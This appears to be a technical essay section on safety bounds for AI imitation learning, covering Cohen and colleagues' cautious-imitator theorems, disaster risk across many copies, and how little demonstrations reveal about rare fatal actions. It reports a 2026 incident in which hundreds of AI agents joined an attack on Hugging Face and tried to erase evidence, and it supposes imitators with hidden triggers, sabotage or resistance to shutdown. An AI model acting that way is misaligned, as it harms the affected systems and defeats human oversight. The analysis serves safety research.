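*Beyond Exponential Decay* offers two replies. One is that errors matter mainly at a few key tokens. The paper cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. If errors at the other 91% are harmless, a 100-token text has nine key tokens, and at a 1% error rate per token it succeeds 91% of the time. But the success rate still falls as the text gets longer. A 10,000-token text has 900 key tokens and succeeds about once in 8,500 attempts.

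The other reply is that models often correct themselves partway through a text. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 1% at each token and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability 10% at each token. As the text gets longer, the chance that the model is off track levels off at about 9% instead of continuing to rise. This fits the observation in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that models can write coherent texts many pages long, which a steady 1% rate of fatal errors would make practically impossible.

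Self-correction answers LeCun's argument only for errors that the model can correct. It can fix a false statement in a draft, but it may not be able to reverse a bank transfer to a fraudster. If the model makes an error on 1% of tokens and one error in a thousand is irreversible, the rate of irreversible errors is 10⁻⁵ per token, and the model has only a 37% chance of producing 100,000 tokens without one.

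## A theorem that carries unlikeliness from demonstrator to imitator

The bounds so far apply to any imitator that ends up close to the human. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues instead design a particular imitator so that they can bound the probability of rare events directly. Their Theorem 5, "Preserving Unlikeliness", limits the probability of any event under the imitator in terms of the event's probability p under the human.

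### The learner

The learner starts with a list of possible models of the human and gives each a prior weight, its initial degree of belief in that model. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the human act. At each step, it shortlists every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it, so the shortlist never has more than 1/α models. The learner then gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, θ, the learner asks the human to choose.

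Suppose there are two actions and two shortlisted models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives 70% and 30%. The minimums are 70% and 10%, so θ is the remaining 20%. If the 90/10 model is correct, the learner chooses the rarer action itself with probability 10%. It also asks the human, who then picks that action, with probability 20% × 10%, or 2%. The total is 12%, or 1.2 times the human's rate.

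The same reasoning works whenever the true model is on the shortlist. The learner's own probability of an action can't exceed the human's, and asking the human adds at most θ times the human's probability, so the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the human in control. Theorems 4 and 5 both rest on this inequality.

### The three theorems

Theorem 2 covers the condition that the true model stays on the shortlist. If its prior weight is w, it stays there at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof tracks the reciprocal of the model's current weight, which never rises on average. With w = 0.5, the reciprocal starts at 2. The true model can drop off the shortlist only if its weight falls to α or below, so for α = 0.05 the reciprocal must reach 20. A non-negative quantity that starts at 2 and never rises on average has at most a 2/20 chance of ever reaching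 20, so the chance that the true model ever drops off is at most 0.1.

Theorem 4 bounds the reverse KL between the imitator's runs and the human's, given that the true model stays on the shortlist. For k available actions and a horizon of T steps,

reverse KL ≤ [k(24/w + 12)]^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / [α(1 − α/w)²] − ln(1 − α/w)

Since the bound grows as T^(2/3), the divergence per step tends to zero as the run gets longer. The total still grows.

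For Theorem 5, let q* be the probability that the disaster happens within T steps and the true model has been on the shortlist the whole time. Then

q* ≤ T²s / [ln(T²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + T^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³, where s = k(24/w + 12)/α³

The constant s comes from another theorem in the paper, which shows that the sum of θ³ over the learner's whole lifetime is at most s on average. The formula for q* is easier to understand through the inequality it comes from:

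p ≥ q* × exp[−(T²s/q*)^(1/3)]

Setting q* = 1 shows that the theorem limits q* to less than 1 only if p is below exp[−(T²s)^(1/3)].

### Putting numbers in

With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.05 and a run of 100 steps, s = 2 × 60 × 8,000 = 960,000 and T²s = 9.6 billion, whose cube root is about 2,125. These values are generous, because the learner already puts half its belief in the right model and the run is short. Even so, the theorem's upper limit on the probability falls below 1, and so tells us something, only when p is less than e^(−2125), or about 10⁻⁹²³. For p = 10⁻⁹, the limit is about 280,000.

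An event with p = 10⁻⁹²³ is far rarer than anything an engineer could need to rule out. The ceiling doesn't fall to 1% until p is about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁶. For very small p, the bound falls roughly as one over the cube of ln(1/p), faster than the reverse KL bound in the earlier section, but the constant in front is enormous.

Theorem 4 gives a bound of about 2,600 nats for the same example. As shown earlier, a reverse KL limit above 20.7 nats places no restriction on an event with p = 10⁻⁹. Other settings don't bring the bound below 20.7 nats, since even a single step with two actions and w = 1 gives 28 nats at the most favourable α. In a discussion of the result, Cohen acknowledged that his KL bound doesn't approach zero however much data the learner has.

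### The additive term returns

Theorem 5 bounds q*, which leaves out the runs in which the true model drops off the shortlist. Nothing limits the chance of disaster in those runs, so the full bound is

q ≤ (Theorem 5's bound on q*) + α/w

In the example, the second term is 0.1, so even if the human would never cause the disaster (p = 0 and q* = 0), the upper bound on the imitator's probability of causing it is 10%. This is the same additive bound as the one from total variation, with α/w in place of ε.

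Engineers can make α/w as small as they like by choosing a small enough α. But s contains α⁻³, so the exponent in the threshold for p grows in proportion to 1/α. The table shows this trade-off for two actions and 100 steps.

| Prior weight w | α | Additive term α/w | Theorem 5 limits q* only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹²³ |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹²³⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 over a 92-billion-digit number |
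| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 1 over a 34-billion-digit number |

The last row has a more realistic prior weight, since a learner that considers a wide range of models can't give any of them much weight at the start.

Setting α too high is dangerous. A reader showed this in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post in which Cohen and his co-authors announced the paper. The reader imagined ten billion equally weighted models, only one of which is right. The others copy the human until the same moment and then all choose the same fatal action. With α = 10⁻⁴, the shortlist has room for 10,000 models, so the right one has a one-in-a-million chance of being on it. If it isn't, the shortlisted models all agree, and the learner takes the fatal action without asking the human. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because α/w is a million. The learner is safe in this example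 if α is below 10⁻¹⁰, because then every model is on the shortlist.

### Is the proof loose, or the learner?

Much of the slack is in the proof. Since θ can't exceed 1, each step can at most double the probability of a run, so

q* ≤ 2^T × p

For 100 steps, the doubling bound is below 1 once p is under 8 × 10⁻³¹, while Theorem 5 requires p under 10⁻⁹²³. For ten steps and p = 10⁻⁹, the doubling bound gives q* ≤ 10⁻⁶. For a single step at that p, it gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, while Theorem 5 is still above 1. In the example, Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound only in runs of more than about 2.9 million steps, where p must be below 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁰⁰⁰ for either bound to be below 1.

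Doubling at every step is very pessimistic, because a trained learner should rarely need to ask. If the values of θ in a run never added up to more than 1, the imitator would be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as the human to cause any disaster while the true model stayed on the shortlist. But Cohen and colleagues can limit θ only on average. A rare disaster might happen mostly in unusual runs where the learner keeps asking, and the smaller p is, the more unusual those runs can be. They give this as the reason their bound is logarithmic instead of a simple limit on the ratio q/p.

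Their toy simulation suggests how loose the constant s is. The imitator of the travel agency employee has about half a million models and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum of θ³ can't exceed the expected number of requests for help, which was in the hundreds. The fact that no client quit is weaker evidence, since 20 simulations without a lost client are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14% per simulation.

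In the discussion under the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked about limiting the probability of catastrophe to 1 + ε times the human's. Cohen replied that he thought the approach could achieve this but he hadn't proved it. He was 75% confident that the gap was a weakness of the proof technique and not of the algorithm. The post includes an invitation to help make the bounds "much tighter".

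The additive term can also be smaller than Theorem 2 states. One over the true model's weight is never less than 1, so the proof still works after subtracting 1 from it. The chance that the true model ever leaves the shortlist is then at most (1/w − 1)/(1/α − 1). With w = 0.5 and α = 0.05 this is 0.053 instead of 0.1, and with w = 0.999 it is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Cohen and colleagues suggest raising w by letting the human act first and treating the updated weights as the new prior. But the models described in the earlier section on likelihood ratios match the human until some unprecedented event, and they keep about a millionth of the weight until it happens. With that much weight on wrong models, the additive term is still 5 × 10⁻⁸ at α = 0.05, or fifty times a base rate of 10⁻⁹.

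### What the theorem establishes

Theorem 5 shows that q* goes to zero as p does, however large the losses from a disaster are. Other imitation theorems assume an upper limit on losses. Most also assume that the environment resets, so the learner can start over after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues allow an environment that never resets and can depend on the entire history, and they allow the human's choices to be random. They describe their results as the first formal ones for an imitator under these conditions.

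The result only partly answers their concern that rarer events can be much worse. In the earlier crude model, an event of probability p causes a loss of 1/p. Theorem 5's upper bound on q* falls only logarithmically as p shrinks, so the event's contribution to the imitator's expected loss could grow without limit. The theorem still bounds the disaster's probability when the loss has no upper limit, but it doesn't bound the expected loss.

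The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the environment and the human respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the human chose it, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. An email client satisfies this assumption if nobody can tell who wrote the message, but a crew violates it if they watch an autopilot more closely than they would watch a human captain.

The main weaknesses Cohen and colleagues identify are that the true model must be on the list and that someone must choose α well. They write that the first requirement, realizability, is infeasible in many contexts, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the best available approximation rarely causes disasters, but they don't prove it. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and they can offer no general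 guidance on making one. They also call the dependence on w a weakness, since α has to be smaller than w and the constant s therefore grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴.

A trained neural network doesn't keep a weighted list of models. Several readers of the post suggested using a group of separately trained networks as the shortlist, but others pointed out that such networks tend to make the same mistakes. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

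### Stopping instead of asking

No tighter version of Theorem 5 seems to have appeared since, but the inequality behind it has turned out to be more useful than the theorem. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Cohen and colleagues, uses the cautious imitator as the reference for a reward-maximising system. As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator's own probability for each action is at most the human's. Any system within b nats of the imitator in reverse KL is therefore also within b nats of the human. Ordinary imitators don't have this property, as the earlier two-coin example showed.

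This inequality also gives a much better bound for a learner that ends the run whenever it would have asked for help. The factor of 1 + θ disappears, since the human never adds a second chance of the fatal action. Multiplying over the steps, the learner is never likelier than the human to produce any run, so

q ≤ p + α/w

for a run of any length. With w = 0.5 and α = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the ceiling is 2 × 10⁻⁹, or twice the human's rate. The price is that the shortlist can now contain up to two billion models, and the learner is likely to stop whenever a few of them disagree. Stopping also has to be safe, which it isn't for a pilot in mid-flight. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at a practical cost. They are reluctant to rely on a group of networks where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible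 account of the human.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to a fixed set of k models, of which at least s are safe (this s is unrelated to the constant in Theorem 5). The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output, divided by the average over all k. After R rejections it abstains. On each try, the chance of producing a given output is at most its average probability under the s safest models, so the disaster rate is at most R times their average rate. If three of five models have a disaster rate of 10⁻⁹ and R = 10, the algorithm's disaster rate is at most 10⁻⁸, with no additive term. The user has to know that three of the models are that safe, but doesn't need to know which ones.

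*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) drops the Bayesian list of models, because updating one takes too much computation in complex environments. It assumes instead that if a human mentor approved an action in one situation, the action is probably safe in similar situations. The learner then needs only a way to measure how similar two situations are. The assumption is weakest where a small difference in the situation makes a familiar action fatal, as when a pilot lowers the nose at fifty metres instead of cruising altitude.

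## Running many copies of one imitator

The bounds so far limit the probability of disaster in one run, but developers can run an imitator millions of times. A person who does ten tasks a day for forty years completes about 146,000. If she causes a disaster once in a billion tasks, the chance that she ever causes one is about 0.015%. The same rate may not be negligible for her imitator, which can do far more tasks.

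### From one run to a million

Suppose that each run ends in disaster with probability q and that N runs are independent. The expected number of disasters is Nq. Each run avoids disaster with probability 1 − q, and all N do so with probability (1 − q)^N. For small q, this gives

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nq)

The table applies the formula to a human with p = 10⁻⁹, an imitator with q = 10⁻⁶, and an imitator with q = 0.01, the maximum that the total variation bound allowed in the earlier examples.

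| Runs | Human, 10⁻⁹ | Imitator, 10⁻⁶ | Imitator, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 1% | about 100% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | about 100% |
| 1 billion | 63% | about 100% | about 100% |

Over a million tasks, people would cause a disaster with probability 0.1%, and the imitator in the middle column with probability 63%. The imitator's expected number of disasters is a thousand times higher than the human one at every N, but its risk is negligible when N is small and serious when N is large. The last row shows that even an imitator with exactly the human's rate would probably cause a disaster in a billion runs. People doing the same billion tasks would be just as dangerous, but many of those tasks might never have been done without the imitator.

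ChatGPT's usage gives a sense of realistic values of N, although ChatGPT is not a pure imitator. It handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. The number is probably higher now, since CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's products had over a billion active users. Most prompts, such as a request for a recipe, offer no way to cause a disaster. Suppose one in a thousand starts a task that does. Then there are 2.5 million risky runs a day, and a disaster would happen about once in 400 days at the human's rate, or two or three times a day at q = 10⁻⁶.

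Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties". If disasters occur at the human's rate and there are 2.5 million risky runs a day, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 99% after about five years. To keep that chance below 1% over one year, q would have to be about 10⁻¹¹, roughly ninety times lower than the human's rate.

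Some runs are riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces (1 − q)^N with the product of each query's own chance of passing safely. For the same average risk, uneven risks make at least one disaster more likely. If a million runs have an average risk of 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% when the risk is spread evenly, 65% when ten runs have a risk of 10% each, and 100% when one run is certain to fail. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour.

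### Guarantees for the whole collection

A developer might prefer a guarantee about all N runs together, because a disaster in any of them counts. Write P^N and Q^N for the distributions over collections of N independent runs by the human and the imitator. The probability of a collection is the product of the probabilities of its runs, so the logarithms add up, as they did over the steps of a single run:

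KL(P^N‖Q^N) = N × KL(P‖Q)

The same is true of reverse KL. A KL of 10⁻⁶ per run therefore becomes 1 nat over a million runs. If p = 10⁻⁹, the imitator's chance of causing at least one disaster in those runs can be as high as 63.5% under that bound on forward KL, or about 20% under the same bound on reverse KL, compared with 0.1% for the human.

Squared Hellinger distance grows at most N-fold over N runs, so the bound requires N times as many recordings to guarantee the same distance for N runs as for one. In the earlier example, about 3,700 recordings guaranteed a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 for one run. Guaranteeing that distance for a million runs together would take about 3.7 billion recordings, or 3,700 human runs for each run of the imitator. Even then, the imitator's chance of causing at least one disaster across those million runs could be as high as 1.7%.

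The total variation for one copy doesn't determine the total variation for many copies, because its growth depends on the kind of error. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) compares two pairs of coins. In each pair, the probabilities of heads differ by 1/N. In the first pair, the human's coin never lands heads and the imitator's lands heads with probability 1/N. Over N flips, the total variation is more than 0.63. In the second pair, both coins are nearly fair, and the total variation over N flips is at most 1/√N, which is 0.001 for a million flips.

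A judge needs only one head to tell the first pair apart, but many flips to notice a slight excess of heads in the second. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers everything in between. If an event has probability p under the human and q under the imitator, then, up to a constant factor, the total variation over N runs that differ only in this event is the smallest of

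1, N|p − q| and √N|p − q| / √[(p + q)(2 − p − q)]

For a rare event, the total variation grows in proportion to N until N reaches about 1/[2(p + q)], at which point the two collections together contain half an event on average. After that, it grows in proportion to √N. For a disaster with p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 2 × 10⁻⁹, this change happens at about 170 million runs.

The next table compares two imitators, each with a total variation distance of 0.01 from the human on a single run. One sabotages 1% of its runs, while the human never sabotages a run. The other gets heads on 51% of coin flips, while the human gets heads on 50%.

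| Runs | Total variation, sabotage | Total variation, biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.998 |

The total variation distance between collections can be large without any danger, as with the biased coin, but a guarantee that allows a distance close to 1 is useless. A developer learns more by bounding q for one run and then using the formula for N runs.

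Likelihood ratios make the advantage of this order clearer. If the imitator is at most c times as likely as the human to produce any run, it can be up to c^N times as likely to produce some collections. With c = 1.01 and a million runs, that factor has more than 4,000 digits. But each run still has a disaster probability of at most c·p, and the chance of at least one disaster can't exceed the sum of the individual chances:

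chance of at least one disaster ≤ N·c·p

For p = 10⁻⁹, this is 0.101%, almost the same as the human's 0.1%. The inequality also holds when the runs are not independent.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of an imitator are unlikely to be independent, because they share weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training). Whatever sets off the disastrous behaviour in one copy may set it off in every copy that encounters it. The trigger could be a date, a news story or an unusual error from widely used software. If an imitator learned one of the programs described earlier, which match the human only until some unprecedented event, all the copies that observed the event would change plans together.

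Suppose a developer runs a million copies once each, and each copy has a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing a disaster. The table compares four ways their failures could be related.

| How the copies fail | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ |
| With probability 1%, 100 random copies fail together | 1 | 1% | 1% |
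| With probability 0.1%, the weights have a flaw that makes each copy fail one time in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| With probability 10⁻⁶, all copies fail together | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

In every row, a single copy behaves the same way on average, so all four imitators can have the same distance from the human on every measure. No bound on a single run can distinguish an imitator whose copies fail independently from one whose copies all fail at once. However the copies are related, the chance that k or more of them fail is at most Nq/k, and the second row reaches this limit for k = 100. The same guarantee for one run is therefore compatible with a 1% chance of a hundred simultaneous disasters and with a chance of almost zero.

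Which imitator is worst depends on the kind of harm. If a single failure is enough to cause a global catastrophe, the imitator whose copies fail independently is worst by far. If the harm is proportional to the number of failures, all four imitators have the same expected harm. But some catastrophes require many copies to fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010. One algorithm selling at the wrong moment would have done little, but trading algorithms with similar rules together briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value.

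Comparing whole collections of runs helps less than one might expect. Suppose the human never causes the disaster and each imitator run causes it with probability one in a million. The total variation between a million human runs and a million imitator runs is 63% if the copies fail independently, but only one in a million if they all fail together. A judge who saw every run would identify the independent imitator 82% of the time, but would hardly do better than guess about the synchronised one. The synchronised imitator is therefore much closer to the human in total variation, even though it can cause a million disasters at once.

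There is some evidence that failures of AI systems coincide. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were not pure imitators, took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those agents could communicate, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs even without influencing each other.

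Many organisations also use the same few models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes this to the cost of building the most capable ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, in fields as different as healthcare and finance.

### Is a human workforce any different?

When people do a million tasks, the work is spread across thousands of individuals, and a trigger that makes one of them dangerous usually leaves the others unaffected. Suppose one employee in 10,000 would sabotage one task in 100, and the rest would never sabotage anything. The average sabotage rate is 10⁻⁶ per task. After the first incident, the employer can dismiss the culprit, which reduces the rate to zero.

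An imitator trained on recordings of the whole workforce might learn the workforce's average rate of catastrophic actions, so that every copy has a rate of 10⁻⁶. Switching off a copy that caused a disaster would not lower the rate, because its replacement would have the same weights. The employer would have to withdraw all the copies or retrain them.

People also check each other, as the crew over Tokyo Bay did, but copies of one imitator may make the same mistakes. If two copies have to approve an action, and each wrongly approves a fatal one with probability 0.001, independent errors would let it through one time in a million. If the copies always make the same mistake, the probability stays at one in 1,000 despite the second approval. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies a similar problem in automated decisions about people. When several firms rely on one model, all of them may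 reject the same person, so applying elsewhere helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. The paper therefore looks at the probability that all the models fail together, rather than at the error rate of each.

However, human errors are not fully independent either. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program so that the other versions can outvote a mistake in one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's test of this idea, in which the separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents using 23 different models, and also found many shared failures.

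Mixing imitators from different developers might therefore help less than it seems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports that, in simulated financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. The paper recommends auditing correlations across populations of systems as well as testing each model. Its experiments don't show whether the pattern holds outside markets or how it changes as the number of agents grows.

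Even imitators built by different developers may share some errors. If the imitators all train on recordings of the same people, their data lack the same rare situations, so they may guess similarly about what a person would do in those situations.

### Limiting the number of runs

Developers could limit the total risk by running an imitator fewer times. The chance of at least one disaster in N runs is at most Nq, whether or not the copies fail together, so a developer who accepts a total risk of 0.1% can allow 0.001/q runs. That number depends on the bound on q. The table uses the earlier ceilings on q for p = 10⁻⁹ and a guarantee of 0.01, and assumes 2.5 million risky runs a day.

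| Guarantee of 0.01 in | Ceiling on q | Runs allowed | Time to use them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | none | – |
| Reverse KL | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| Chi-squared | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 310 | 11 seconds |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 160,000 | 1.5 hours |
| Order infinity | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | about 990,000 | 9.5 hours |

In principle, a cap on the number of runs works for any kind of catastrophe, including those that can happen only once. With a good bound on q, it suits an imitator that makes a few valuable decisions a year, but not a mass-market product. Much of an imitator's economic appeal is that it can do more work than people can. The cap also has to cover everyone who might cause the same disaster. If ten developers each allow themselves a risk of 0.1%, the total risk can be close to 1%, and each new model released under its own cap adds to it.

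Limiting how many copies run at the same time can be a much easier safeguard when the catastrophe requires many of them. If it takes 100 copies acting together to crash a market, a developer who never runs more than 99 at once rules out that crash, whatever the value of q. This works only if the developer knows roughly how many copies the disaster requires, other developers' systems don't join in, and earlier copies can't leave behind preparations that later ones build on.

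### Stopping after the first failure

Another reply is that a developer can switch the imitator off as soon as something goes wrong. This can prevent later disasters, but it does not change the chance of a first one. How many it prevents depends on how the failures are related.

If a million copies run one after another and each independently has a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing a disaster, stopping after the first disaster reduces the expected number only from 1 to 0.63. Stopping helps far more when the weights have a hidden flaw. In the third row of the earlier table, a flawed imitator would cause about 1,000 disasters in a million runs, and stopping after the first would prevent all the others. Stopping prevents no disasters if all the copies fail at the same moment.

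With 2.5 million risky runs a day, an hour's delay in stopping them allows about 104,000 more runs. At a rate of one disaster per 1,000 runs, the flawed imitator would cause about 104 more disasters. People also have to notice that something has gone wrong before they can stop the runs. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026).

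Stopping therefore works for disasters that society can survive one at a time, that people notice quickly and that don't all happen at once. A scraped car or an undeserved refund meets these conditions. So does a fatal plane crash, because an airline can withdraw the autopilot before the next flight. A fault that an imitator plants in thousands of computer systems may not meet them, because months could pass before anybody finds it.

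The policy fails completely for catastrophes that leave no chance to respond, such as the release of a pandemic pathogen, or a system that takes control and prevents people from switching it off. Jones and colleagues make the same point about high-stakes risks, where one failure can be catastrophic. In those cases the developer has to make Nq small before the first run.

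## What demonstrations can teach about actions humans almost never take

To make Nq small before the first run, a developer has to obtain a small q from the training data, which are recordings of people who almost never cause disasters. That rarity makes people good to imitate, but it also makes their disaster rate hard to learn. From n recordings without a disaster, a learner can conclude that the rate is probably not far above 1/n, but it can learn almost nothing about how far below 1/n the rate is.

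### Two people with the same record

Suppose a learner imitates either Ana or Ben from n recordings, each covering one occasion on which the person could take a fatal action. Ana never takes it, Ben takes it with probability 1/n, and they otherwise behave identically. Ben's recordings contain no fatal action with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% for large n. When that happens, the learner can't distinguish his recordings from Ana's, so it has to give the fatal action the same probability q whichever of them it is copying.

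Setting q to 0 copies Ana perfectly but misses Ben's habit, while setting it to 1/n copies Ben perfectly but makes the copy of Ana cause disasters that Ana never would. The best compromise in squared Hellinger distance is q = 1/(4n), which leaves the copy about 1/(4n) from both Ana and Ben. A learner that always draws the same conclusion from the same data is therefore at least that far from one of them at least 37% of the time.

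A clean record of n demonstrations can't determine the ratio between the imitator's rate and the human's either (see the section on likelihood ratios), but it does rule out rates much higher than 1/n. Someone with a rate of 10/n would produce a clean record in only about one of every 22,000 sets of n demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues prove a limit of the same size for imitation in general. Their example has only two situations, two actions and two candidate policies. If each of T steps can earn a reward of up to 1, any learner loses at least a constant times T/n on average for at least one of the two policies. The limit holds even if the learner can consult the demonstrator while it acts, and even if a wrong action is easy to recover from.

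These results limit how faithful a copy can be, but safety doesn't always require a faithful copy. A learner that never takes an action missing from the recordings has q = 0 in both cases, which makes it safer than Ben. But the same rule would prevent an imitator from landing on a river after both engines fail, if nobody had recorded a river landing. The rule is also hard to apply, because in most tasks the exact history never repeats. Almost everything the imitator could do is missing from the recordings in some sense, so the rule needs a way to decide which new actions are similar enough to old ones.

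### The probability of something that has never happened

Log loss discourages a learner from giving zero probability to unseen actions, because the loss becomes infinite if the human takes one even once. Zero is the best choice on the training recordings alone, but developers usually judge a model on recordings they kept out of training, which may contain an action missing from the training set. A learner that does well on new data therefore has to give some probability to every action the old data haven't ruled out.

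The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a classic answer to how much. Suppose that at the start every rate r between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A person with rate r has a clean record after n trials with probability (1 − r)^n, so a clean record makes the plausibility of each r proportional to (1 − r)^n. The probability of the action on the next trial is the average of r under these weights:

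∫ r(1 − r)^n dr / ∫ (1 − r)^n dr = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an action that never appears in n recorded trials as 1/(n+2). The estimate is about 0.1% after 1,000 trials and about 10⁻⁶ after a million. Reaching 10⁻⁹ takes a billion trials without the action, about as many as all the jet departures since 1959. An imitator that takes the action at the estimated rate, for as many trials as it has recordings, has about a 63% chance of taking it at least once.

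The rule does worse when there are many possible actions. If a language model treats 50,000 possible tokens alike, the rule gives each unseen token a probability of 1/(n + 50,000) after n recorded choices. After 1,000 recorded choices that used only 20 different tokens, the unseen tokens would together have a probability of 98%.

A different starting belief gives a very different answer. Suppose the learner begins 50% sure that the human never takes the action, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates. After n clean trials, that second half has shrunk to a share of 1/(n + 2). Within it the average rate is also 1/(n + 2), so the probability of the action is

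1/(n + 2)²

About 31,600 clean trials now bring the estimate down to 10⁻⁹. The improvement comes entirely from the initial 50% belief that the human never takes the action, and the learner can't tell from these trials whether that belief was right. If the human's true rate were 10⁻⁶, all 31,600 trials would still be clean with probability 97%, and the learner would reach the same estimate, a thousand times too low. This error is harmless for a fatal action, but the learner would make the same error about a rare action that saves lives.

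### How many recordings the cloning theorem needs

Behaviour cloning's bound on squared Hellinger distance, 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, has the same dependence on 1/n. If the human never causes the disaster, that bound is also a ceiling on q, so guaranteeing q ≤ 10⁻⁹ takes

n = 2 × 10⁹ × ln(|Π|/δ)

recordings of whole runs.

| Candidate policies | δ | ln(candidates/δ) | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 4.2 billion |
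| 1 million | 0.01 | 18.4 | 37 billion |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 34.5 | 69 billion |
| Every setting of a million 8-bit parameters | 0.01 | 5.5 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |

The third row is more relevant to safety than the second. With probability δ the guarantee fails and q could be anything, so δ has to be as small as the rate the developer wants. Because δ is inside the logarithm, lowering it to that rate less than doubles the number of recordings.

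The last row is pessimistic, since many settings of a network's parameters give almost the same policy. Foster and colleagues show that the distance is about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a simpler family in which the scores behind the probabilities are linear in d parameters. A policy with a million parameters would then need about 10¹⁵ recordings, still about a million times the number of jet departures in history.

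A better proof could not reduce the number of recordings in the first row by much. By the argument about Ana and Ben, any method needs at least 250 million recordings to give the same guarantee for two candidates, and the theorem requires 17 times that many.

### Situations that nobody recorded

The imitator also needs to have seen the situations in which it acts. If a situation comes up with probability s in each recording, n recordings all miss it with probability (1 − s)^n. The missing mass is the total probability of the situations they miss, and its average value is

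Σ s(1 − s)^n

with one term for each situation. Common situations almost always appear in the recordings, and extremely rare ones add little to the sum. The worst are those with s close to 1/n, and even they contribute no more than 0.37/n each. The average missing mass is therefore at most 0.37 times the number of possible situations, divided by n. For a million situations and 100 million recordings, that is 0.37%. By a concentration bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, the missing mass in this example exceeds its average by less than 0.014 percentage points with probability 99%.

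The recordings themselves give a good estimate of the missing mass, which is the chance that the next recording shows a new situation. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of recordings whose situation appears exactly once. On average, this share equals the missing mass with one recording fewer. If 3,700 of a million recordings show a situation that appears nowhere else, the next recording has about a 0.37% chance of showing a new one. A developer can use this to estimate how often the imitator will face an unfamiliar situation, but not what the human would do there.

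The same paper analyses an imitator that copies the recorded frequencies in every situation it has seen and picks actions at random in all others. Its proof shows that the average loss comes only from the unseen situations, even if the demonstrator varies her choices. This is consistent with the limits above because the average is over all the datasets the learner might have received. Suppose the human takes a fatal action at a rate of 10⁻⁹ in a familiar situation that is recorded a million times. With probability 99.9% the recordings contain no disaster, and the imitator never causes one in that situation. With probability 0.1% they contain one, and the imitator repeats it at a rate of one in a million. Averaged over datasets, the imitator's rate is exactly the human's.

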